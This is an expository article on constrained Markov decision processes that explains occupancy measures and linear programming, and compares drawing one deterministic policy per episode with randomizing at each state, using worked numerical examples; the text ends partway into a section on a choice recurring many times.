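# Drawing one policy per episode or randomizing at every state: two ways to use chance in constrained decision processes

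## Policies, occupancy measures and why a cost budget can call for chance

A constrained Markov decision process models an agent that makes a series of decisions and collects reward while keeping another quantity, the cost, within a limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions, one to maximize and the others to restrict what the agent may do. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list routing in telecommunication networks, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance among its uses. When the limit applies to the average cost, the best behavior is sometimes partly random, even for an agent that knows everything about its situation. The agent can pick one complete plan at random before it starts, or it can randomize at every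 decision.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each state-action pair, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each state-action pair.

In a small example, a vehicle passes two junctions in turn. At each one it can go fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slow, for a reward and cost of 0. The junctions are the states, and the vehicle reaches the second whatever it does at the first. One pass through both junctions is an episode, or run. The vehicle has an expected-cost budget of 0.5, meaning that the total cost of an episode, averaged over all sources of chance, may not exceed 0.5.

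For tasks with no fixed end, theorists usually multiply the reward and the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Ending the run with probability 1 − γ after every step, without discounting, gives the same expected totals, so a discounted task is much like an episode of random length. The two-junction task is short and needs no discounting.

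A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so the vehicle has four: fast-fast, fast-slow, slow-fast and slow-slow. A per-state randomized policy gives each state fixed action probabilities, and the agent draws a new action at every visit. If the right action depends on the time left, the step number becomes part of the state. An ex ante lottery is a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The agent draws one before the episode and follows it to the end. Chen and colleagues use the name "mixing policies" for a slightly wider class, in which the drawn policy may itself be randomized.

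The table compares the four deterministic policies with one that goes fast with probability 1/4 at each junction.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the budget of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast-fast | 2 | 2 | no |
| fast-slow | 1 | 1 | no |
| slow-fast | 1 | 1 | no |
| slow-slow | 0 | 0 | yes |
| fast with probability 1/4 at each junction | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The only deterministic policy within the budget has zero reward and zero cost. The random policy earns 0.5 on average, although any single run costs 0, 1 or 2. No policy within the budget earns more on average, because reward equals cost at every step, so an average reward above 0.5 would mean an average cost above the budget of 0.5.

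### The occupancy measure

It is easiest to see why chance helps if we describe a policy by how often it leads to each state-action pair. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected, possibly discounted, number of times that each pair occurs in an episode. For state s and action a the formula is

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the probability, under that policy, that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a there. For an episode with a definite end we can set γ = 1, and d(s, a) is then a plain expected count. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, use it in this sense, as the expected total time that a process spends in each pair before it ends. Others, such as Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, multiply the discounted sum by 1 −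 γ, so that the entries add up to 1 and become frequencies. This changes nothing of substance so long as the budget is on the same scale. For the vehicle that goes fast a quarter of the time, the occupancy measure has four entries: 1/4 for "fast" and 3/4 for "slow" at the first junction, and the same again at the second.

Expected reward depends on the policy only through these numbers. To see this, write out the expectation step by step and then collect all the terms that belong to the same pair:

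E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ Σₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a) = Σₛ Σₐ r(s, a) d(s, a)

The last expression is linear in d because each entry appears once, multiplied by a fixed number. Replacing the reward r with the cost c gives the expected cost in the same form. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost, even if their rules differ. Linearity also means that an occupancy measure halfway between two others has an expected reward and an expected cost halfway between theirs. A lottery over policies produces such in-between measures. If the agent follows one policy with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, its expected counts are the average of theirs with those weights.

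The problem is linear in d but generally not in the action probabilities. If going fast at the first junction decided whether the vehicle reached the second, the expected reward would contain the product of two action probabilities and so would not be linear in them. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes the main attraction of the occupancy view as turning a problem that is nonconvex in the policy's parameters into a linear program.

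### The constrained problem as a linear program

A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves it. To put the decision problem in this form we need to know which tables of numbers are the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries must be non-negative, and visits must balance. For every state s′,

Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

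The left side counts all visits to s′. On the right, μ(s′) is the probability that the episode starts there, and the remaining sum counts arrivals from any state, including s′ itself. In discounted problems, as Grontas and colleagues recall, these conditions are also sufficient, so any table that meets them comes from some per-state randomized policy, whose action probabilities are the table's proportions within each state. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the episodic version, with one balance equation per state and time step. For the vehicle, these equations only require the two entries at each junction to add up to 1.

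The whole constrained problem is now:

- maximize Σₛ Σₐ r(s, a) d(s, a)
- subject to the balance equations and d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair
- and Σₛ Σₐ c(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ b, where b is the budget.

Without its last line, the program describes the ordinary, unconstrained problem. For that problem with a finite horizon, *Optimization Frameworks &amp; Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible corresponds to a solution of the program that is also within ε of optimal, and vice versa.

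The usual shortcut for unconstrained episodic problems is backward induction, which finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out that this method no longer works once there is a budget, since the optimal policy may have to randomize. In the two-junction example, backward induction would choose the action at the second junction without considering the first, but whether going fast there stays within the budget depends on how often the vehicle goes fast at the first.

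### The picture

We write x₁ and x₂ for the probabilities of going fast at the first and second junctions. These two numbers determine the whole occupancy measure, so we can draw each possible measure as a point in a square.

```
x2: fast at junction 2

 1    slow-fast o---------------o fast-fast
                |               |
                |               |
                |               |
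 1/2            +               |
                | \             |
                |   *           |
                |     \         |
 0    slow-slow o-------+-------o fast-slow
                0      1/2      1
                        x1: fast at junction 1
```

The four deterministic policies are the corners. The budget requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, and the slanted line marking its edge separates slow-slow from the other three corners. Only points in the small triangle at the lower left satisfy the budget. Expected reward is also x₁ + x₂, so every point on the slanted line is optimal, including the star at (1/4, 1/4). At either end of the line, the vehicle randomizes at only one junction. At (1/2, 0), for example, it tosses a fair coin at the first junction and always goes slow at the second.

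With more states and actions, the square becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. Its corners are still the deterministic policies, and a budget still cuts off part of it along a flat surface.

### Why an unconstrained problem never needs chance

A linear expression over a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, or along a whole edge or face if several corners tie. Without a budget, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, so some deterministic policy is optimal. For the vehicle, that policy is fast-fast, with a reward of 2.

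The same conclusion follows without geometry. The expected reward of a lottery is a weighted average of its policies' rewards, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best policy. Similarly, with per-state randomization, the average over the actions drawn at each state is no better than the best single action. Rawat also recalls a stronger result, proved by Blackwell in 1965, that a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state in a finite discounted problem.

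Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty on cost gives an unconstrained problem, but solving that problem may not identify the right policy. In the vehicle example, a penalty of λ per unit of cost makes going fast worth 1 − λ. The best policy is fast-fast if λ is below 1, which exceeds the budget, and slow-slow if λ is above 1, which earns no reward. At λ = 1 every policy ties, so the penalty does not single out the right one. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. For some problems in a family that includes constrained ones, no fixed reward function has the same set of optimal solutions, because every reward function has a deterministic optimum and some of these problems do not.

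### When the budget does call for it

The budget is irrelevant if an optimal policy of the unconstrained problem already fits it. If none does, every constrained optimum of a finite discounted problem has an expected cost equal to the budget, as Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If a constrained optimum left some budget unused, a small share of the unconstrained optimum could be mixed into its occupancy measure. The reward would rise, because the unconstrained optimum earns more. The cost would rise too, but for a small enough share it would stay within the budget, so the original policy could not have been optimal. This argument needs only linearity and the fact that mixtures of occupancy measures are themselves occupancy measures, so it also applies to the two junctions. Mixing a 1/4 share of fast-fast, which has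 cost 2, into slow-slow, which has cost 0, brings both the expected cost and the expected reward to 0.5.

So if the budget binds and no deterministic policy costs exactly the budgeted amount, every optimal policy randomizes. The vehicle's deterministic policies cost 0, 1 or 2, so with a budget of 0.5 every optimal policy must randomize. A budget of 1 also binds but does not require chance, because fast-slow costs exactly 1 and earns 1, the most that any policy could earn for that cost.

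Ruling out randomization can greatly reduce the reward. In Rawat's example, an owner decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine, which has either low or high mileage. The engine starts with low mileage, and replacements may make up at most 20% of decisions, after discounting. Replacing every high-mileage engine would earn 5.34 but exceed this budget. The best deterministic policy within the budget never replaces the engine and earns 3.45. The policy found by linear programming replaces a high-mileage engine with probability about 0.41, uses the whole budget and earns 4.67.

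A little randomness is usually enough. One budget adds one cut, and each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones, as (1/2, 0) lies between slow-slow and fast-slow. There is therefore always an optimum that mixes just two deterministic policies, and Rawat gives the general count as at most K + 1 policies for K budgets. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a matching result for per-state randomization, which is that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In another of Rawat's examples, a factory with 18 states, 8 actions and one carbon budget, the optimal policy randomizes between dirty and clean energy in a single state.

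Some continuous problems don't need a randomized policy. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, show that, under suitable conditions, a deterministic policy can be optimal despite the constraints if every individual state has probability zero, both at the start and after any transition. The policy can then use the randomness in the state instead of a coin flip. The vehicle has only two states and a fixed route, so its policy has to randomize.

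### Two ways to carry out the random solution

The linear program determines how often each action should occur on average, but not when the agent makes its random draws. One option is a per-state randomized policy. The vehicle draws at the first junction, going fast with probability 1/4, and draws again independently at the second junction with the same odds.

The other way is an ex ante lottery. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves that in episodic problems, every per-state randomized policy has the same occupancy measure as some lottery over deterministic policies. For the vehicle, one such lottery puts probability 1/4 on fast-fast and 3/4 on slow-slow. The vehicle draws one policy before it sets off and follows it through both junctions.

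## Converting a lottery into a randomized policy and back

In the two-junction task, a 1/4 chance of fast-fast matches a 1/4 chance of "fast" at each junction because the vehicle reaches both junctions whatever it does. In most problems, though, early actions affect which states the agent reaches later. The lottery's weights and the policy's action probabilities then differ, and converting between them requires a calculation.

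### From a lottery to a policy

Suppose a vehicle chooses between two routes. Route a leads to junction x with probability 0.9, and route b with probability 0.1. If the vehicle reaches x, it goes fast or slow before the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends immediately. Under policy A, the vehicle takes route a and goes fast at x. Under policy B, it takes route b and goes slow. Before the episode starts, a lottery selects one of the two policies, each with probability 1/2.

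The conversion has two steps. The first is to average the occupancy measures of the policies, using the lottery's weights. We write ρ for the average, since the letter d will soon stand for a number of payoffs. The second step is to divide each entry of ρ by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

| State and action | Policy A | Policy B | Average, ρ | Converted policy, π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
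| start, route a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| start, route b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x, fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| x, slow | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The converted policy goes fast at x with probability 0.9, although the lottery gave policy A a weight of only 0.5. A reaches x nine times as often as B, so nine in ten vehicles that arrive at x are following A and go fast.

Averaging the action probabilities directly does not reproduce the lottery's behavior. The averaged policy goes fast at x with probability 0.5. Like the lottery, it reaches x in half of all episodes, but it goes slow there in 25% of episodes, compared with 5% for the lottery. If going slow at x blocked other traffic at a cost of 1, the averaged policy's expected cost would be five times the lottery's.

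To see why the formula works, recall the balance equations. They are linear, so the average ρ satisfies them too. Now write ρ(s) for the total of ρ over the actions in state s. By the definition of π, ρ(s, a) = ρ(s) π(a | s), and the balance equations become

ρ(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

This is the equation for the expected number of visits under π. With discounting, it has only one solution. The difference between two solutions satisfies the same equation without the initial-state term, so its total absolute value is at most γ times itself and must be zero. The expected number of visits to s under π is therefore ρ(s), and π has the occupancy measure ρ.

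Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove the same fact without discounting. Their "cemetery" is a costless final state that the process never leaves. If the expected number of steps before reaching it is finite, the policy computed from an occupancy measure has that same occupancy measure. The formula would divide by zero in a state with ρ(s) = 0, but the agent never visits such a state, so the policy can take any action there. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same ratio for long-run averages and also allows any action in unvisited states.

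### Equal counts, different runs

The lottery and the converted policy have the same expected counts, but they do not produce the same runs. The converted policy draws again at x, independently of the route, so the vehicle can take route b and then go fast, which it would never do under A or B.

| Run | Lottery over A and B | Converted policy |
|---|---|---|
| route a, fast at x | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| route a, slow at x | 0 | 0.045 |
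| route a, misses x | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| route b, fast at x | 0 | 0.045 |
| route b, slow at x | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| route b, misses x | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In both columns, the probabilities of going fast add up to 0.45 and those of going slow add up to 0.05. But 9% of the converted policy's episodes are runs that the lottery cannot produce.

Two ways of acting can be equivalent in two senses. They may have equal occupancy measures, which guarantees equal expected totals for any reward or cost that depends on the current state and action. Or they may give every whole run the same probability, a stricter relation that Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, call outcome-equivalence. Outcome-equivalence implies equal occupancy measures, since we can compute the expected counts from the probabilities of runs. The converse is false, as the table shows.

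Which relation matters depends on the question. The expected number of slow passages through x depends only on the counts. The probability that a vehicle takes route a and then goes slow depends on whole runs, and is 0 in one case and 0.045 in the other.

### From a policy to a lottery

The reverse conversion replaces a per-state randomized policy with deterministic policies, weighted so that their occupancy measures average to the same ρ. Feinberg and Rothblum call this splitting in *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012). A policy can be split at just one state, so that each resulting policy takes a single action in that state and agrees with the original everywhere else. Splitting at every state produces fully deterministic policies.

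For a single state y, let σ be the original policy and let σₐ be the version that always takes action a at y. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, prove that in a discounted problem exactly one set of weights works if σ ever reaches y:

weight of σₐ = (expected times that σ takes a at y) / (expected visits to y under σₐ)

Both numbers include discounting. At junction x the formula gives 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 for "fast" and 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for "slow". These match the action probabilities because the vehicle visits x at most once and its action there doesn't affect whether it arrives.

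When the agent can return to a state, the lottery weights can differ from the action probabilities at that state. Suppose there is a single state with two actions: "wait", which leads back to the same state, and "leave", which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent tosses a fair coin at each visit to choose an action. Its expected discounted number of visits is 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 20/11, of which 10/11 are waits and 10/11 are departures. An agent that always waits makes 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 discounted visits, and one that always leaves makes 1. The lottery with the same occupancy measure as the fair coin therefore draws "always wait" with probability 1/11 and "always leave" with probability 10/11. The weight on "always wait" is small because each draw of it adds 10 discounted waits.

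The same effect appears in the engine-replacement example from Rawat's survey, where the optimal policy replaces a high-mileage engine with probability about 0.41. To match that policy's reward of 4.67, a lottery between "always replace" (reward 5.34) and "never replace" (reward 3.45) must give them weights of about 0.65 and 0.35. An owner who drew "always replace" with probability 0.41 would stay well under the budget and earn less reward than the budget allows.

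When a policy randomizes in several states, Denardo and colleagues give an algorithm that treats ρ as a stock to use up:

1. Pick any deterministic policy that uses only actions with a positive entry in ρ.
2. Give it as much weight as possible before some entry of ρ runs out.
3. Subtract what it has used, drop the exhausted action, switch to a remaining action in that state, and repeat.

We can apply this to the converted route policy, whose entries are 0.5 for each route, 0.45 for "fast" and 0.05 for "slow". If we start with "route b, fast", each unit of weight uses 1 unit of route b and 0.1 units of "fast". Route b runs out first, at a weight of 1/2, which leaves 0.4 units of "fast". Switching to route a gives "route a, fast", which is policy A. It uses 0.9 units of "fast" per unit of weight, so "fast" runs out at a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 4/9. Switching to "slow" gives "route a, slow", which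 gets the remaining weight of 1/18.

Each policy in this sequence differs from the one before it at exactly one state. This holds in general for Feinberg and Rothblum's algorithm, and it makes the lottery easier to inspect.

The result differs from the lottery we started from. If the algorithm begins with policy A instead, "route a" and "fast" are both used up when A reaches a weight of 1/2, and B takes the other half. For consecutive policies to differ at only one state, the sequence must then include an intermediate policy with zero weight. Denardo and colleagues show with an example that such zero weights are sometimes unavoidable.

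| Deterministic policy | Original lottery | Lottery found by splitting | Independent draws at start and x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: route a, fast | 1/2 | 4/9 | 0.45 |
| B: route b, slow | 1/2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| route a, slow | 0 | 1/18 | 0.05 |
| route b, fast | 0 | 1/2 | 0.45 |

All three lotteries have the same occupancy measure, and so do infinitely many others. If c is the weight of "route a, slow", any c between 0 and 1/18 works, with weights of 1/2 − c on A, 9c on "route b, fast" and 1/2 − 9c on B. Each lottery therefore determines the per-state policy in every state the agent visits, but many lotteries can give the same policy. Converting a lottery into a policy and then splitting that policy may produce different deterministic policies from the original ones.

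### How many policies a lottery needs

The number of deterministic policies in a problem grows exponentially with the number of states, but a lottery rarely needs many of them. By Carathéodory's theorem, if a point in d-dimensional space is a weighted average of points from some set, it is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. In the plane, any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. The number of policies that suffice therefore depends on how many numbers the lottery has to match.

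Matching the whole occupancy measure is the most demanding requirement. Denardo and colleagues bound the number of deterministic policies needed by counting the state-action pairs that the randomized policy uses, subtracting the number of states it visits, and adding one. The route policy uses four pairs in two states, so three deterministic policies are always enough. A policy that used all 8 actions in each of 18 states could need up to 127.

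Often only the expected values of a few payoffs matter. With d payoffs, each deterministic policy gives a point whose d coordinates are its expected payoffs, and a lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic policies can match the expected payoffs of any given policy. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove this for any payoffs whose expected values are finite under every policy. These payoffs can be sums of rewards or other properties of the whole run, such as whether the agent arrives before a deadline.

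In their example, a commuter can cycle to work or take a train, which a strike is likely to delay. The two payoffs are the probability of arriving within 40 time units and the expected travel time. The deterministic policies include "always try the train", "always cycle", and mixed plans such as "try the train twice, then cycle". Suppose the commuter wants to be on time with probability above 90% and to travel for less than 27 time units on average. No deterministic policy achieves both, but a lottery between "always try the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. The general bound for two payoffs is three policies, but here two are enough.

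With J constraints, there are J + 1 expected values to match, the reward and J costs, so matching an arbitrary policy can take J + 2 policies. A constrained optimum needs only J + 1, as Rawat's count has already shown. With one constraint, the lotteries fill a polygon on a chart of expected cost against expected reward. A mediocre policy may lie in the interior, where it can take three corners to match it, but an optimal policy lies on an edge, where two are enough. With more constraints, the edge becomes a flat face with one dimension fewer than the whole, so one fewer policy is needed.

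Piunovskiy and Zhang prove the J + 1 bound for undiscounted problems with non-negative costs, including problems where the process never ends under some policies. They assume some continuity conditions and a policy that satisfies the constraints at a finite total cost. They also assume that any policy with an infinite expected duration has an infinite total in the objective or in one of the constraints, which a small fixed cost per step is enough to ensure. Policies with an infinite expected duration then cannot be optimal, so the argument can ignore them.

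Constraints that do not bind can further reduce the number of policies needed. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that r + 1 deterministic policies suffice if the binding constraints span only r dimensions. Two constraints on the same quantity, for instance, count as one. In finite discounted problems, Denardo and colleagues add that the policies in an optimal lottery can again form a sequence in which neighbors differ at one state. With a single budget, the lottery then chooses between two deterministic policies that differ only in the action they take at one state.

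Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extend the d + 1 bound to problems with very general state spaces, provided that the chance of a long episode shrinks to zero at a common rate under all policies. They also propose a formula for the smallest number of deterministic policies that can match given payoffs. For an occupancy measure with those payoffs, the formula gives one plus the dimension of the smallest face of the set of occupancy measures that contains it. If several occupancy measures have those payoffs, the number is the lowest of the results.

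That many policies are always enough, but the formula can overstate the minimum, as the route example shows. Let the payoffs be the probability of taking route a and the probability of going fast at x, with targets of 0.5 and 0.45. Only one occupancy measure meets these targets, and it lies in the interior of a two-dimensional polygon, so the formula gives three. But the lottery over A and B meets both targets with two policies, because A and B are opposite corners of the polygon and the diagonal between them passes through this point. The proof relies on the assumption that the smallest face around a mixture contains only mixtures of the same policies, which is false for a diagonal. The d + 1 bound does not depend on that step.

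### Kuhn's theorem and the product lottery

Splitting preserves expected counts but not the probabilities of runs. Kuhn's theorem, from game theory, gives a conversion that preserves both. Game theorists call a lottery over deterministic plans a mixed strategy, and a rule that draws an action at each decision a behavioral strategy. The theorem states that if a player has perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have observed and done, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavioral strategy that gives each run the same probability, and vice versa.

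The theorem can hold even though the converted route policy failed to reproduce the lottery's runs, because the theorem allows both kinds of strategy to use the full history of the run. Kuhn's conversion computes the probability of each deterministic policy given the history so far, and sets the action probabilities accordingly. A vehicle that reached x by route a must be following policy A, so it goes fast with probability 1, while one that came by route b goes slow with probability 1. The resulting strategy tosses a coin only at the start, and its runs have exactly the lottery's probabilities. The earlier conversion ignored the route, so it had to randomize between fast and slow at x.

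Under Main and Randour's (2022) simple test, two strategies are outcome-equivalent if they assign the same action probabilities after every history that can occur. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) proves the step from mixed to behavioral strategies in a framework that doesn't represent the game as a tree. This step requires perfect recall. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) shows that without it, behavioral strategies are less powerful than mixed ones. For example, a vehicle that forgot its route could still coordinate its two choices by drawing a policy in advance, but not by tossing a coin at x.

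The step from a per-state randomized policy to a lottery is simpler. The agent makes all its random draws before the episode, one for each decision point, and writes down the results. The list of results is a deterministic policy. This is the product lottery, and the probability that it selects a policy φ is the product of the separate draws:

w(φ) = Πₛ π(φ(s) | s)

For the route policy, A has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, as in the last column of the table of lotteries. The proof of Main and Randour's 2025 result uses the same idea. It represents all of a strategy's random choices as one sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and each sequence corresponds to one deterministic strategy.

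The product lottery gives each run the same probability as the per-state policy, as long as no decision point occurs twice in a run. Under the lottery, the probability of a run is the probability of its transitions multiplied by the total weight of all the policies that agree with the run's actions. The probabilities of the draws for unvisited states add up to 1, so this total weight is the product of π(a | s) over the states on the run, which is also the factor that the per-state policy gives.

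The agent need not list the policies, which number over a million with just 20 decision points and two actions at each. It can instead draw an action for each decision point and store the 20 results. It could also delay each draw until it reaches the decision point, which is the same as per-state randomization if no point ever recurs.

### States that the agent revisits

If the agent returns to a state, it must repeat its first action there under a deterministic policy, but it draws an action again under a per-state randomized policy.

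In the wait-or-leave problem, there is a 1/4 probability that the coin-tossing agent waits exactly once and then leaves. The only two deterministic policies, "always wait" and "always leave", cannot produce this run, so no lottery over them can either. Denardo and colleagues cite a similar example, a problem with two deterministic policies in which no randomized policy has the same run probabilities as any lottery over the two.

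Here the product lottery even gets the expected counts wrong. It selects "always wait" with probability 1/2, so the expected discounted number of visits is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, compared with about 1.8 for the coin-tossing agent. Splitting corrects the counts by lowering the weight of "always wait" to 1/11, but the resulting lottery still cannot produce the missing runs.

The lottery can reproduce the runs only if it includes policies that can act differently on a later visit to the same state. For the coin-tossing agent, these are the plans "leave at once", "wait once, then leave", "wait twice, then leave" and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each plan is deterministic, but its action depends on the time as well as the state. Denardo and colleagues recall the general result that any policy whose action probabilities depend only on the state and the time has the same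 run probabilities as some lottery over deterministic policies whose actions depend only on the state and the time. If the probabilities also depend on earlier events, the deterministic policies may have to depend on them too.

The lottery can then contain infinitely many policies. Main and Randour observe that an agent who tosses a coin in every round of an endless task can produce uncountably many sequences of actions, so an equivalent lottery must range over uncountably many deterministic plans. Infinitely many of these plans require infinite memory, so Kuhn's theorem fails for agents with finite memory.

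In episodic problems with a fixed number of steps, we can easily prevent decision points from recurring by making the step number part of the state. "At the junction on step 3" and "at the junction on step 7" are then separate decision points, so the product lottery over finitely many deterministic policies gives every run its correct probability. The drawback is a larger table of states.

Per-state randomization can also be seen as a kind of repeated lottery. If a policy randomizes between two actions in just one state, the agent can draw one of two deterministic policies each time it enters that state and follow that policy until it returns. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* describes such policies this way. In an ex ante lottery, the agent makes this draw only once.

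### Episodes with no limit on their length

The conversion from lottery to policy relied on discounting or on episodes with finite expected length. Without either, a policy that changes over time may have an occupancy measure that no stationary policy has. A stationary policy is one whose action probabilities in each state stay the same throughout.

The wait-or-leave problem without discounting shows this. Suppose the agent leaves with probability 1/2 at its first visit, 1/3 at its second, 1/4 at its third, and so on. The probability that it is still there after t visits is 1/(t + 1), which falls to zero, so the agent is certain to leave eventually. But the expected number of waits is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. The occupancy measure is therefore 1 for "leave" and infinity for "wait".

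A stationary policy that leaves with a fixed probability p has (1 − p)/p expected waits, which is finite for every p above 0. If p = 0, the expected number of waits is infinite and the agent never leaves. So no choice of p gives infinite expected waits and an agent that eventually leaves. The conversion formula divides 1 by infinity and returns a leaving probability of 0, so the converted agent waits forever.

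Finite lotteries have the same difficulty. Main and Randour give an example in which a randomized strategy is certain to reach a target and has an infinite expected reward on the way, while every deterministic strategy either reaches the target with a finite reward or never reaches it. No finite lottery over the deterministic strategies can have both certain arrival and an infinite expected reward. A finite lottery can, however, be certain to arrive and have an expected reward above any chosen number, and Main and Randour prove that finite lotteries can approximate randomized strategies in this way whenever the expected payoffs are well defined. In discounted problems the total discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the difficulty cannot arise.

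### Continuous states

The continuous problems mentioned earlier are at the other extreme. No single state has positive probability in them, and the state itself can replace the coin flip. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) call such problems atomless in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. They prove that for every policy in a discounted atomless problem with bounded rewards, however it randomizes, some deterministic policy has the same expected total for each of finitely many rewards and costs.

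Consider a one-step example in which the state is a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Going fast costs 1 and earns a reward of u, and going slow has no cost or reward. An agent that goes fast with probability 1/4 in every state has an expected cost of 1/4 and an expected reward of 1/8. An agent that goes fast exactly when u lies between 3/8 and 5/8 has the same expected cost and reward without randomizing. The choice of interval matters, because going fast only when u is below 1/4 has the same expected cost but an expected reward of only 1/32.

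The two agents have equal expected totals but different occupancy measures, since the first goes fast some of the time in every state and the second always goes fast in a quarter of the states. With another cost, say for going fast when u is above 0.9, their totals would no longer match, and the deterministic agent would need a new rule. For a single step, Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a classical result about the values that several continuous measures can take together, guarantees that a deterministic rule with matching totals exists. Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem extends this to many steps.

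## What can happen in a single episode

Two ways of acting can have the same occupancy measure and still produce different runs, as in the example of the vehicle with two routes. The occupancy measure fixes how often the agent makes each choice on average, but not whether costly choices tend to fall in the same run. A method that concentrates costly choices in the same runs can therefore have the same expected cost as one that spreads them out, but a very different worst case.

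### Going fast a quarter of the time

In the two-junction task, there are many ways to go fast with probability 1/4 at each junction. Here are three:

- The all-or-none lottery draws fast-fast with probability 1/4 and slow-slow with probability 3/4.
- The at-most-one lottery draws fast-slow with probability 1/4, slow-fast with probability 1/4 and slow-slow with probability 1/2.
- With separate draws, the vehicle randomizes independently at each junction.

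All three have the same occupancy measure, so each has an expected reward and an expected cost of 0.5. Their single runs differ.

| | All-or-none lottery | At-most-one lottery | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cost 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| Chance of cost 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 6/16 |
| Chance of cost 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Chance of any cost | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| Variance of the cost | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

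The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For a cost C made up of C₁ at the first junction and C₂ at the second, it is

Var(C) = Var(C₁) + Var(C₂) + 2 Cov(C₁, C₂)

The first two terms are 3/16 each in all three cases, because the cost at each junction has the same distribution in each case. The covariance, which measures how much the two costs rise and fall together, is 3/16 for the all-or-none lottery, −1/16 for the at-most-one lottery and 0 for separate draws. It accounts for the whole difference in variance.

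The safest method depends on what we want to avoid. If the vehicle carries enough fuel for one fast passage but not two, a cost of 2 leaves it stranded, and the at-most-one lottery is best because its cost never reaches 2. If the police impose the same fine for one fast passage as for two, the all-or-none lottery is best, with a 1/4 chance of a fine. Separate draws come second in both cases, so neither lotteries nor per-state randomization is safer in general.

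Every other arrangement involves the same trade-off. Let q be the probability of going fast at both junctions, which can range from 0 to 1/4. The chance of cost 2 is q, and the chance of any cost is 1/2 − q, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

The same holds for any cost that takes whole-number values from 0 upward, since its mean is the sum of its threshold probabilities:

E[C] = P(C ≥ 1) + P(C ≥ 2) + P(C ≥ 3) + …

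A run with cost 3, for instance, contributes to exactly three of these terms. If two methods have the same expected cost and one has a lower chance of reaching some threshold, it must have a higher chance of reaching another. For non-negative costs that are not whole numbers, an integral replaces the sum and the conclusion still holds.

### A choice that comes up a hundred times

The gap between the methods grows when the same choice recurs. Suppose the agent visits a certain state 100 times in every episode, whatever it does there. A risky action in that state costs 1, and the agent should take it on 10% of visits on average.

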